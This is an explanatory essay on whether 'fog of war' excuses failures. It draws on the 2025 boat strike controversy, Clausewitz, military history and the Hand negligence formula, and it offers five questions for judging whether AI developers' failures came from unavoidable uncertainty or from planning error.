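# The fog of war as an explanation for AI failures: telling unavoidable uncertainty from planning error

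## What the fog of war is, and why critics call it an excuse

The fog of war is the uncertainty people face about the enemy, their own side and the situation around them when they must make decisions in a conflict. Writers usually credit the phrase to Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), the Prussian officer whose widow published his unfinished book *On War*. Officials and commanders use it to explain why an operation went wrong, and soldiers and historians have long objected that such explanations excuse poor planning and weak intelligence. The objection is now relevant beyond war because companies that develop artificial intelligence explain some of their failures in similar terms.

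The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the critics a fresh example at a Cabinet meeting on 2 December 2025. On 2 September, US forces had fired on a small boat off Venezuela that they alleged was smuggling drugs. Two men survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth cites ‘fog of war’ in defending follow-on strike* (2025), Hegseth had authorised the attack and watched it live, but learned of the second strike only "a couple of hours" later. Mitchell (2025), in *‘Fog of War’*, reported Hegseth's explanation that he did not personally see survivors because the boat was on fire, and that he did not stay for the rest of the mission. "This is called the fog of war," Hegseth told the press. He added that Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, had made the correct decision and had full authority to do so. Democrats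 were by then speaking of war crimes, as Groves, Lichtenberg and Mascaro (2025) noted in *As Democrats cry ‘war crimes,’ Hegseth claims ‘fog of war’*.

### Hertling's reply

Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general whose last post was commanding US Army Europe, according to War Room (2025), objects to Hegseth's use of the term in The Bulwark's *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse*. He explains that Clausewitz used fog as a metaphor for the limits of perception: incomplete intelligence, contradictory reports, fear, haste, and people's tendency under pressure to mistake their assumptions for facts. Hegseth had used it for smoke on a video feed. Hertling therefore considers what the camera could show irrelevant. He thinks the important questions are what the leaders thought they were seeing, what information they relied on, and whether they exercised judgement before ordering another missile.

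Hertling argues that nobody can eliminate uncertainty in war, and says he never completely succeeded against it in his own combat service. But competent leaders can reduce it by slowing down and questioning their assumptions, and modern armed forces have built that discipline into their procedures. Before a strike on a small boat, people are supposed to confirm the target, identify it by sight, weigh the expected harm against the military gain, and tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. If those procedures broke down on 2 September, the breakdown caused the failure, not the uncertainty they were meant to handle. If operators saw survivors and somebody missed, dismissed or overrode their report, Hertling calls that a failure of leadership and moral judgement. "Uncertainty is inevitable; cascading error is not," he writes. He also worries that a senior official who blames the fog leaves the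 officers who carried out the order to answer for it.

Much of Hertling's argument, including its most important points, is conditional because he did not know what the operators had seen. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025), a later report, found that Bradley sought advice from Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, before he ordered the second strike. Since he stopped to consult a lawyer, he presumably knew there were survivors on the boat. Smoke on Hegseth's screen may then explain why Hegseth did not know about the two men, but it cannot explain why they died. Hegseth's two statements are also hard to reconcile, because if Bradley's decision was correct, it needed no excuse, and the fog was relevant only to what Hegseth himself could be expected to answer for.

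The boat strikes and the argument about them continued. Turse (2026) reported in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* that 227 civilians had died in the first year. A Pentagon report of August 2026, covered in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), put the number at zero. A gap that large looks like a disagreement over who counts as a civilian, which better pictures would not resolve.

### Where the phrase comes from

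Clausewitz wrote that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in "a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty", but he never used the phrase "fog of war". Elsewhere he used twilight and moonlight for the same idea. The earliest known use of the exact phrase is in an 1836 poem by McDonald Clarke about the Battle of Bunker Hill, in which the fog hangs over a rampart under fire. It became a military term in 1896, when Lonsdale Hale, a retired colonel of the Royal Engineers, defined it in *The Fog of War* as commanders' frequent ignorance of the real strength and position of both their friends and their foes.

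The literal sense is therefore older than Hertling allows. HistoryNet's *Fog of War*, which repeats the mistake of crediting Clausewitz with the phrase, includes dust, gun smoke and smokescreens in the fog, along with mental confusion. Hegseth used the phrase loosely, but this was hardly a blunder, and Hertling's argument does not depend on it being one.

Hale's mention of friends matters because a commander can order friendly units, unlike the enemy, to report their positions, and so can reduce some of this ignorance. The US Army took the same practical view a century later. Its field manual FM 6-0, *Mission Command* (2003), lists four kinds of fog: information that is missing, misread, conflicting, or so plentiful that nobody can find what matters. (By 2014 the Army had given the number FM 6-0 to a different manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*.) In the last three cases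 the information has already arrived. Only missing information resembles what people usually mean when they say that nobody could have known, and even then the question remains whether anyone looked for it. The manual recommends collecting better data, stating assumptions openly where facts are lacking, reasoning carefully from what is available, and taking preventive measures, so a staff that has neglected all of these is partly responsible for its own uncertainty.

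### Friction, the larger idea

Clausewitz gave much more thought to friction, his word for the many small difficulties that make simple things hard in war. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* quotes his best-known line on it, "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult," along with his explanation. He wrote that countless minor incidents, which nobody can really foresee, combine to lower performance below the goal, and that the military machine looks easy to manage but every part of it consists of individuals. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) describes friction as the condition that accounts for the gap between war on paper and war in reality. Clausewitz's own illustration was a traveller who hopes to cover two more stages before nightfall and gets poor horses. Garard replaces it with a flight that meets a series of individually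 unremarkable delays. The aircraft comes in late and goes to another gate, it needs maintenance, the crew runs out of permitted hours, and the airline cancels the flight.

According to a summary in Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war*, the historian Eugenia Kiesling argued in her 2001 article *On War Without the Fog* that Clausewitz made far more of friction than of fog, and was right to. The layout of *On War* supports her. Its first book covers danger, physical exertion, intelligence (meaning reports about the enemy) and friction in successive chapters, then gathers all four under the heading of general friction. Clausewitz treats bad information as one source of friction and gives it no separate theory. In the chapter on intelligence, he warns that most reports are false and that fear makes them worse. He asks for a commander with the judgement and firmness to act sensibly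 on poor reports, and does not treat the poor reports as an answer to criticism.

The choice of image affects where blame falls, because nobody is responsible for fog, while friction occurs in a machine that someone is supposed to maintain. Clausewitz's first known use of "friction" was in a complaint about his own army. Watts (1996), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces it to a letter he wrote in the field with the Prussian army on 29 September 1806 to his future wife, Marie von Brühl. The army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, one of whom, his mentor Gerhard von Scharnhorst, was "paralyzed by constant friction with the opinions of others". Less than three weeks later, Napoleon's forces destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. Clausewitz complained before the defeat, so his criticism can't be attributed to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge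 an outcome more foreseeable once one knows that it happened.

Watts recounts that by 1811, in a lecture at the Berlin war college, Clausewitz was attributing friction to chance events, which affect everything, and to the difficulties that keep people from carrying out a precise plan precisely. From then on, "friction" covered both unavoidable bad luck and a muddled chain of command, which the king of Prussia could have fixed by choosing one commander. Much of the later trouble with the fog of war as an excuse comes from using one word for both.

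Terence Holmes argued in a 2007 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that commentators have dwelt on the chaos in *On War* and neglected how much planning it demands. He reads Clausewitz as asking for plans that predict the enemy's responses and build them in, whereas the usual reading is that those responses are bound to upset any plan. On Holmes's reading, Clausewitz also treats good prediction as a source of advantages that might decide a war. Friction makes every plan hard to carry out, and according to Holmes, Clausewitz developed his idea of military genius to address this problem. In the last book of *On War*, which is about war plans, Clausewitz himself writes that nobody in their senses ought to start a war without first being clear about what they mean to achieve by it and how they mean to conduct it.

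### Can technology lift the fog?

In the 1990s some American officers thought the fog of war would soon disappear. Admiral William Owens proposed linking sensors and weapons so that commanders could track most or all of the objects that mattered inside a cube about 200 nautical miles on a side. In 1993 a Washington study group expected information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy". If they had been right, there would have been no fog left to use as an excuse.

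Barry Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had headed part of the official study of air power in the 1991 Gulf War, thought they were wrong. Watts (2004), in the revised edition of *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, argues that friction is a structural feature of combat and is unlikely to disappear whatever the technology. His historical evidence is the Gulf War, which the United States and its allies won with the most advanced weapons of the day. He thinks the friction on the winning side was not appreciably different in scope from what the Germans met when they conquered France in 1940. This is a historian's judgement rather than a measurement, and Watts concedes that arguments about future wars can only be indirect, but he offers several. Strategic surprise keeps happening. The knowledge an army needs is scattered among many people, as economic knowledge is, and no centre can gather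 it all. Evolution has limited what humans can take in, and data from air combat suggest that the human in the cockpit still has the most influence on the result. Technology can shift the balance of friction between two opponents, which Watts thinks matters more than whether it lowers the total.

Mike Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions, reaches a similar conclusion from experience in *Living With Fog and Friction* (2016). He objects to the doctrine of "information superiority", which holds that good decisions depend chiefly on the amount and quality of incoming information. He uses a standard model of decision-making devised by the fighter pilot John Boyd, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Information feeds the first two stages, but whether the loop produces anything useful depends on training and the chain of command. Good training can enable a crew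 to function on incomplete or even false information, and a crew without it can waste excellent information. Each new network link is also another possible point of failure, and a larger flow of information makes the few good reports easier to miss. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), in the Naval War College Review, makes the compatible point that sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some friction but amplify other kinds and may introduce new ones.

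The first day of the Somme, 1 July 1916, shows what these writers mean. Geographical Imaginations quotes the historian John Keegan on the British telephone lines, which ran back from the front trench to a series of headquarters but stopped at the edge of no man's land. Once the infantry climbed out, their generals lost track of them. The army had issued rockets, lamps, flags, carrier pigeons and tin triangles for the men's packs, but none of it was much use that day. The Royal Flying Corps had also successfully rehearsed a method in which an aircraft flew low and sounded a klaxon, the men below lit red flares, and the crew marked the flares on a map. In battle, the men would not light the flares because doing so immediately drew enemy fire.

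Two different things went wrong there, and the fog of war probably explains only one of them. With the equipment of 1916, no general could have known where his leading companies were, however diligent he was. This is irreducible uncertainty, meaning what no reasonable inquiry could have settled before the decision. The flare scheme looks much like a planning error, which is a failure to find out, heed or provide for something when doing so was possible and worth the effort. An infantryman, if asked, would almost certainly have seen the danger of lighting a flare beside himself in the middle of an attack.

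### "There was no fog" and "fog is no excuse"

Critics of the phrase tend to conflate two claims. The first is that there was no fog. In SOFREP's *The Bolduc Brief*, retired brigadier general Donald Bolduc argues this about the boat strike. He accepts that fog is real in general, but says that commanders had clear intelligence and ample time in this case, and that leaders were hiding behind a confusion that did not exist. The second claim is that there may well have been fog, but it excuses nothing because coping with it was the job. Hertling mainly argues the second, but he also draws on the first when he remarks in passing that the wounded men were probably visible.

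Bolduc's and Hertling's claims are best considered separately because different evidence bears on each. Video, message logs and testimony about who knew what would test Bolduc's. Testing Hertling's would require the procedures and some account of whether people had trained in them and followed them. A recording that showed nothing but black smoke would refute only Bolduc's claim, while proof that the crew had followed a sound procedure exactly would weaken only Hertling's.

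Watts and Pietrucha refute the sweeping version of the first claim, that modern sensors have abolished the fog, but their arguments strengthen the second. If uncertainty is permanent, everyone knows to expect it, and a commander who has made no provision for it cannot call it a surprise. Pietrucha's advice is to "plan for disorder rather than promising perfection". Watts borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek the idea that in a very complex system one can often predict the general pattern of events without predicting any particular event. A commander may not know which radio will fail but can be quite sure that one will, which is reason enough to carry a spare. On Garard's reading, Clausewitz thought much the same about friction, which never goes away but can be reduced by habit, settled method and hard, realistic training.

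Taken strictly, however, Hertling's argument that a breakdown in procedure rules out fog as the cause would make every accident somebody's fault. People carry out procedures, and people tire and mishear, so some procedures will break down even in the best-run army. Clausewitz would have called this friction, and he thought some of it was impossible to foresee.

It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a planning error as unavoidable friction, and Watts himself comes close to doing so. In 2004, more than a year after major combat in Iraq had ended, he described the difficulty of turning victory into a stable country as "fundamentally a manifestation of friction". In the same passage he quotes the strategist Antulio Echevarria, who says that the American way of war tends to avoid thinking about how to turn military triumphs into strategic successes. Not thinking about the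 next step is a planning error in the ordinary sense, but calling it friction makes it sound like a property of war. Watts is a careful writer with no one to protect, and an official with a career at stake will find this mistake even easier to make.

"Fog" and "friction" each cover both problems that nobody could have prevented and things that somebody should have checked. Only the facts of a particular case can separate the two, and the five questions that follow are meant to help do that.

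The loosest version of the excuse cites no particular facts. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, gave it at the end of Errol Morris's 2003 film *The Fog of War*. He said the phrase means that war is too complex for the human mind to take in all the variables, that our judgement and understanding "are not adequate", and that as a result "we kill people unnecessarily". Geographical Imaginations objects that this reverses Clausewitz's idea and makes it an ethical defence, or a distraction. The objection seems right, because Clausewitz concluded from uncertainty that a commander needs better judgement, while McNamara concluded that judgement would never be enough. An explanation this general fits every failure equally well, including those that a telephone call would have prevented.

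AI developers write post-mortems, which describe an incident, its causes and the changes that followed. These contain the same reasoning in three forms: the system was too complex for anyone to foresee the fault, the behaviour was new, or the warning signs look clear only in hindsight. Any of these may be true of a given failure, but somebody might still have been able to find the problem beforehand with reasonable effort.

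## Five questions for telling uncertainty from planning error

Historians have developed ways of examining how armies explain their defeats. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the political scientist Eliot Cohen and the historian John Gooch asked why competent, well-equipped forces sometimes fail badly. They distrusted accounts that blamed everything on one incompetent general. They looked for tasks that an organisation needed to perform and did not, and sorted what they found into failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt.

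An organisation fails to learn when it ignores experience it could have used, whether its own or someone else's. The US Navy did this in 1942, when about a dozen German submarines humiliated it for nine months. By then the British had fought U-boats in two wars and knew that merchant ships were safer in escorted convoys. According to *The Anatomy of the Long War's Failings* (Hoffman, 2009), the Americans were slow to introduce convoys and had to relearn the lesson in combat.

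A failure to anticipate is a failure to prepare for a future danger. Cohen and Gooch's example is Israel in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked and surprised a highly regarded intelligence service. The retired Israeli general Gershon Hacohen argues in *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) that the emphasis on intelligence let the army's senior command deny and cover up many other deficiencies. Bad intelligence can explain why the troops at the front had little warning, but not why the defence depended so heavily on warning. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) examines the leadership's conduct before the war as risk management, which includes both how likely the generals thought an attack was and what they did about that possibility.

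Failures to adapt happen after events have begun. At Gallipoli in August 1915, British troops landed at Suvla Bay against light opposition, but their commanders did not push them quickly to the heights inland, and Ottoman reinforcements got there first. Cohen and Gooch, quoted by Hoffman, write that such failures "suggest an inability to handle the changing present".

Hoffman applied the scheme to Iraq, where Watts had seen friction. American planners did not anticipate the need to guard Iraq's munitions stocks or the consequences of dissolving the Iraqi army. The US Army had discarded what it learned about insurgents in Vietnam. In 2007 the government adopted a strategy built on practices that Hoffman thinks it should have used in 2004. Friction is a poor description of most of these failures when they are listed separately.

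Cohen and Gooch name the failure, list the critical tasks that nobody completed, chart how each level of command handled them, and trace a path through the chart. Doughty (1990), in *Military Misfortunes: Pitfalls in Understanding*, objects that everything depends on the first step, and that historians disagree about what the failure was in most of the famous cases. Doughty, who then headed the history department at West Point, also finds the three categories far too broad. He compares using them to making a pathologist choose between poor health, accident and suicide as the cause of every death.

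### Chance and lack of knowledge

Another problem with using Cohen and Gooch's categories to judge an excuse is that they all describe failures, so they have no place for a defeat that nobody could have prevented. A distinction from engineering looks more promising. When engineers estimate the risk that a structure will collapse, they separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) uses the wind on a building as an example. Wind loads vary at random, and more data won't change that. But engineers estimate the usual strength of those loads from past records, and better records will improve the estimate.

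Classing an uncertainty as chance or as lack of knowledge doesn't settle whether it excuses a failure, because the same uncertainty can be classed differently in different models. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic, or due to lack of knowledge, if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory, or due to chance, if not. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey, takes the same view of computer systems that learn from data. Stresses already in the rock may determine the date of the next large earthquake, but engineers treat the date as chance because measuring all the stresses would mean taking the ground apart. The line between irreducible uncertainty and planning error also depends on how hard it would be to reduce the uncertainty.

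Which situations a developer tests also matters, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof, a program has to predict an outcome in situation B, where a hidden switch determines the outcome. All its data come from situation A, where the outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the switch. A million more observations of A would not reduce the program's uncertainty about B, but one observation of B would remove it. Data that rarely include B help little. If one test in 100,000 resembles B, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A company that says it tested a system at length has therefore not shown that the fault was hard to find, because its tests may have rarely or never included the situation that reveals it.

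A black swan is an event so far outside experience that nobody could have imagined it, and a perfect storm is a rare coincidence of known events. In *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”* (2012), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of engineering at Stanford University, associates black swans with uncertainty from lack of knowledge and perfect storms with uncertainty from chance. She says people in industry and government have used both images as "excuses to wait for an accident to happen" before they manage a risk. *Thinking the unthinkable*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites her on this point and notes that writers have applied the black-swan label to the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

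Paté-Cornell considers true black swans extremely rare. According to *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses* (2012), a Stanford press release, the AIDS virus is one of her few examples. The parts of a perfect storm have all happened before, so analysts can estimate how likely they are to coincide if they account for how one event can make another more likely. One of her cases is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where a tsunami about 14 metres high struck a plant designed for waves of at most 5.7 metres. PR Newswire's *Government, Industry Can Better Manage Risks Of Very Rare Catastrophic Events* (2012) reports that the design did not account for large tsunamis recorded in the same area in 869 and 1611, the later one perhaps 20 metres high. These records suggest that the danger was not unimaginable, though a fair judgment of the engineers also depends on how well they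 understood the records when they set the design height.

Paté-Cornell accepts that for the few events that really are new, nobody can assess the risk in advance. People can only watch for early signals and respond quickly. More generally, she advises monitoring precursors and near misses, reinforcing the system, and planning the response before it is needed.

### The questions

The five questions below are a way to apply these ideas to a particular failure. The list is original to this report, and no court or army uses it in this form.

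1. Did someone inside the organisation already have the missing fact, or raise the doubt? This comes from the US Army's point that fog includes information which has arrived and which people have misread or overlooked, and from Hertling's concern about reports that somebody dismissed.
2. If not, could someone have found it beforehand at a cost that was small beside the expected harm? This is the practical side of epistemic uncertainty, with a cost limit taken from the law of negligence.
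3. Had this kind of failure happened before, there or elsewhere? Cohen and Gooch's failure to learn is the source, along with Paté-Cornell's precursors and near misses.
4. Was there a safeguard that would limit the harm however the unknown turned out? Paté-Cornell calls this reinforcing the system, and Pietrucha's advice to plan for disorder has the same purpose.
5. Did people act promptly on the first signs of trouble? Slowness here is what Cohen and Gooch call a failure to adapt.

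An incident usually has several elements, such as the original fault, the delay in noticing it and the extent of the damage, and the five questions apply to each one separately. An element can be attributed to uncertainty only if nobody in the organisation knew of the problem, no practical check would have found it, nothing similar had happened before, a reasonable safeguard was in place, and people responded promptly. If any of these conditions fails, the element is at least partly a planning error. This test is strict, but a failed condition counts only against the part it concerns. An organisation that responded slowly is responsible for the extra harm the delay caused, but may still be blameless for the original fault. The same procedure works when several faults coincide, as some accident theorists expect in complex systems.

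Paté-Cornell has found that human errors often originate in the way managers train, inform and reward their staff. Calling part of a failure "human error" therefore doesn't settle whether planning was at fault, and the questions apply to the managers too.

*Predictable Surprises*, published in Harvard Business Review, draws a similar distinction for companies, between disasters that nobody could have predicted and those that managers should have seen coming. It attributes poor preparation to psychological, organisational and political barriers. These barriers may explain why a company missed something, but the company still cannot claim that nobody could have known.

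Whether a failure counts as new depends on how broadly it is described. Any failure is new if described in enough detail, since none repeats exactly, and old if described as broadly as "software has faults". The same problem arises in legal debates about AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers a proposal that courts should treat alignment failures, in which a system does something its makers did not intend, as foreseeable as a class even if nobody could foresee the particular instance. The paper agrees that this helps establish some duty of care, but denies that it settles how to divide the fault among several parties.

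Philosophers also disagree about how specifically a person must have foreseen a harm to be blamed for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, so that she falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers think John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that exactly such an injury might follow. Others think it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. For judging organisations, it is most useful to treat two failures as the same kind if the same check or safeguard would have dealt with both.

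### The sinking of the Anna C

The cost limit has a well-known precedent in law. On 4 January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a New York pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied outside her. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the ropes that held the Anna C, then cast off a line between her row of barges and the neighbouring one. Soon afterwards all six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the Anna C. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore the previous afternoon, and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

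In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly at fault because the bargee was away. He found no general rule in the earlier cases and reasoned that there could be none, because the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. The probability rises if a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where tugs are always moving barges about. The burden includes more than wages, since a bargee has to go ashore at times and the barge must not be his "prison".

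The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The bargee in this case had been gone for 21 hours and had invented a story to explain his absence.

The court also considered the collision and the sinking separately. It did not blame the owner for the barges breaking loose, because it saw no reason to think the men from the tug would have listened to a bargee's protest, so the owner could recover the whole cost of the collision. But a bargee on board would have found the leak and called for the pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Keeping someone on board was a safeguard against any problem with the moorings, including a mistake by strangers that the owner could not predict.

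The same arithmetic works for a developer. Suppose that a check before release costs $20,000 and catches 60 per cent of faults of a certain kind, and that such a fault would do $50 million of harm if it reached the public. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a teaching text, defines the benefit of a precaution as the amount by which it reduces the expected cost of accidents. If p is the chance that the system has such a fault, the benefit of the check is:

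0.6 × p × $50,000,000 = $30,000,000 × p

The imperfect check saves more than its $20,000 cost, on average, when p is greater than 1 in 1,500. A perfect check would break even at 1 in 2,500. If p is 1 in 100, the imperfect check saves an average of $300,000.

The burden includes the cost of any delay to the release, so it can be much larger than the price of the check. If the delay costs $580,000, the burden becomes $600,000, and the check is worth running only if the chance of a fault exceeds 1 in 50. A good-faith dispute about whether a developer should have run a particular check may well depend on the cost of the delay.

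Hand's formula is still contested as law. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes it as controversial and arguably misunderstood. Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that it fails, although lawyers often cite it as a model of an efficient rule. As the title suggests, one difficulty is that a firm can take every worthwhile precaution and still leave other people to bear the remaining risk. This is a serious objection when deciding who should pay, but it matters less for telling uncertainty from planning error, because a firm may owe its victims compensation without having planned badly.

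### When nobody knows the chance

The formula needs a value for P, but a developer rarely has a reliable one, and a good record helps less than it seems to. After 50 comparable releases without a fault of the relevant kind, a developer could conclude, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that the chance of such a fault is below about 6 per cent per release. Establishing that the chance is below 1 in 1,500 would take about 4,500 releases without such a fault.

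Structural engineers have the same trouble with more familiar materials. Li and colleagues calculate that a structure with an average strength of 50 units and an average load of 20 has about a 1 in 370 chance of failure, given certain amounts of variation in each. If the true average strength is 45, the same formula gives about 1 in 100, so a modest error in one estimate nearly quadruples the risk. Their paper sets out ways to express the probability of failure as a range or a distribution when the data do not support a single figure.

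A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. Suppose some of a developer's engineers put the chance of a fault at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 10,000. If the lower estimate is right, a $20,000 check prevents an average of $3,000 in losses, for a net loss of $17,000. If the higher estimate is right, the check yields an average net saving of $280,000. A manager who cannot tell which estimate is right can average the two, weighting each by how credible it is. The check is then worth running if the higher estimate gets more than about 6 per cent of the weight.

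Paté-Cornell notes that the standard theory of rational choice combines chance and ignorance into a single probability in this way. She adds that a decision-maker may also be ambiguity-averse, disliking unknown odds more than known ones, which would usually be a reason to pay more for information. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (2017) finds that when nobody knows the probability of an accident, a negligence rule is likely to perform better than strict liability, under which the injurer pays no matter how careful it was. If that is right, a standard of reasonable care remains useful even when the odds are unknown.

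An investigator can also run the calculation backwards. A developer who skipped the $20,000 check acted as if the chance of a fault were below 1 in 1,500. The investigator can ask what justified that confidence, and having no idea of the chance does not justify it. The developer's own files may contain an answer. *Operational Agency* (2026), which applies Hand's formula to AI, counts content filters, human oversight and bans on creating certain sub-agents among the burdens. It suggests that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply the estimates of probability and loss that are usually guesswork, and that lawyers could obtain those assessments as evidence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns against presuming that developers can accurately predict good outcomes but cannot predict harm.

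### Commanders and developers

Most of the differences between a developer's position and a commander's weaken the excuse. The commander faces an enemy who hides, deceives and attacks at the worst moment, and waiting for better information can lose the battle. A developer can usually choose when to release its product, and it can postpone the release, begin with a few users or withdraw the product. Competitors put it under real pressure, but they do not attack it while it tests. It can also run the actual system as often as it can afford to, while an army cannot rehearse against the actual enemy. In Hale's terms, much of the developer's fog is ignorance about its own side, which includes the system it built.

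This is usually true, but there are exceptions. Some users try hard to defeat a system's protections, and an engineer dealing with a live outage may have as little time as any military officer. A developer can also test its system thoroughly and still not know what millions of people will do with it.

Developers have a better excuse than army officers in one respect, because they lack settled doctrine. Armies write manuals and teach their officers about past disasters. The Australian Army, for example, makes Cohen and Gooch mandatory reading for captains. An officer who leaves out a step has often left out something the army had written down and taught. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* treats the industry standards a court might use to judge an AI developer's care as still to come, and mentions a future standard from NIST, the US standards agency, as one possibility. Until such standards exist,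 it is harder to say which checks a competent developer would have run.

How far a lack of doctrine excuses anyone is debatable. Having a doctrine was not enough for the US Army in Iraq, because it was the wrong one. Hoffman quotes John Nagl, a counterinsurgency specialist, as saying that most Army officers in 2003 knew more about the American Civil War than about fighting insurgents. Courts have also not always accepted the absence of an industry standard as a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a proposal on the duties of AI developers, recalls the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, in which tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court weighed the cost of a working receiver against the lost cargo. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Hand, who also wrote this opinion, held that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting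 available devices. So the lack of doctrine is a reasonable excuse for missing an unusual check, but a poor one for skipping a cheap and obvious one.

### Could someone always have looked harder?

A sceptic may object that the five questions turn every unknown into a planning error. After any failure, a critic can say that the organisation should have investigated or, if it had no reason to, that it should have checked whether there was one.

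Philosophers know a regress similar to the critic's that leads to the opposite conclusion, that nearly everyone is excused. Suppose John thought the button was a light switch. His ignorance excuses him unless it was his own fault, perhaps because he had thrown away the operating booklet unread. But if he did not realise at the time that throwing it away was wrong, he has an excuse for that too, and the blame has to rest on something he did even earlier. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, explored this reasoning as a neglected argument for scepticism about moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it threatens to undermine blame quite generally.

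The five questions avoid the philosophers' regress because they concern what an organisation could reasonably have done, whether or not anyone consciously did wrong. The cost limit restrains the critic's regress because an inquiry must have been worth its cost given what people knew before the failure. Hindsight bias makes it difficult to reconstruct what they knew.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a system contains one serious fault, which is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 places. Each $20,000 check covers one place, and the other figures are as before. Any one check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the fault, so it saves $300 on average and is not worth running. Checking every place would cost $20 million and save an expected $300,000. Once the fault appears, it is clear which check would have caught it, but nobody had a reason to choose that check beforehand.

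A clue changes the calculation, because if a tester has complained about one of the places, or another company has had trouble there, the chance of a fault in that place might rise to 1 in 100. The same check would then save $300,000. So it matters whether anyone had raised a doubt and whether the failure had happened before, since the developer could have used either clue to decide where to start an affordable search.

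The same limit applies to looking for clues. Spending a day collecting the staff's worries and other companies' accident reports takes little effort and could suggest several places to look, so an organisation that never does it has a poor excuse. An inquiry into whether that day was well spent would take about as much effort and probably find less. The regress stops when another inquiry would not be worth the effort.

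The limit weakens as the possible harm grows. If the fault could do $50 billion of harm instead of $50 million, a check would pay at odds of 1 in 1.5 million, and all 1,000 checks would be worth running even with no clue to where the fault lies. Here the sceptic is largely right, and almost any failure to look will count as a planning error. A safeguard that limits the harm wherever the fault lies may be a better investment than more checks, because nobody has to guess the right place.

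## Pearl Harbor, 1941: warnings that look clear only afterwards

The best-known argument that people often cannot recognise important clues comes from a study of Pearl Harbor. On the morning of 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. They killed more than 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged 21 ships, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*. The United States could read Japan's diplomatic code at the time, and much of the intelligence it had collected seemed afterwards to point clearly to an attack on the harbour. Some people accused the commanders in Hawaii of negligence, and others suspected President Franklin Roosevelt of leaving the fleet as bait to bring the country into the war.

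### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter offered a less sinister explanation in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She divided the evidence into signals, which were relevant to the coming attack on Hawaii, and noise, the much larger mass of reports that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. The signals were scattered among several agencies, and nobody could pick them out of the noise in advance. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other reports suggested an attack on Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and that earlier false alarms had made people less watchful. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

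Three of the signals show how this worked. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of Congress's findings by the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, gives the details.

In the autumn of 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in Pearl Harbor and their positions. A message of 15 November, which the Americans translated on 3 December, described relations with the United States as critical and asked for the reports at least twice a week, at irregular intervals and with extra secrecy. To anyone who knows the outcome, Tokyo seems to be choosing a target, but the Japanese were also looking into naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama, Manila and elsewhere, and had a reputation for collecting all the information they could. No senior officer in Washington saw a special meaning in the Honolulu messages. Even after the war, Congress's investigators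 declined to call them a bombing plan, and Japanese witnesses did not list them among the information the attackers had used.

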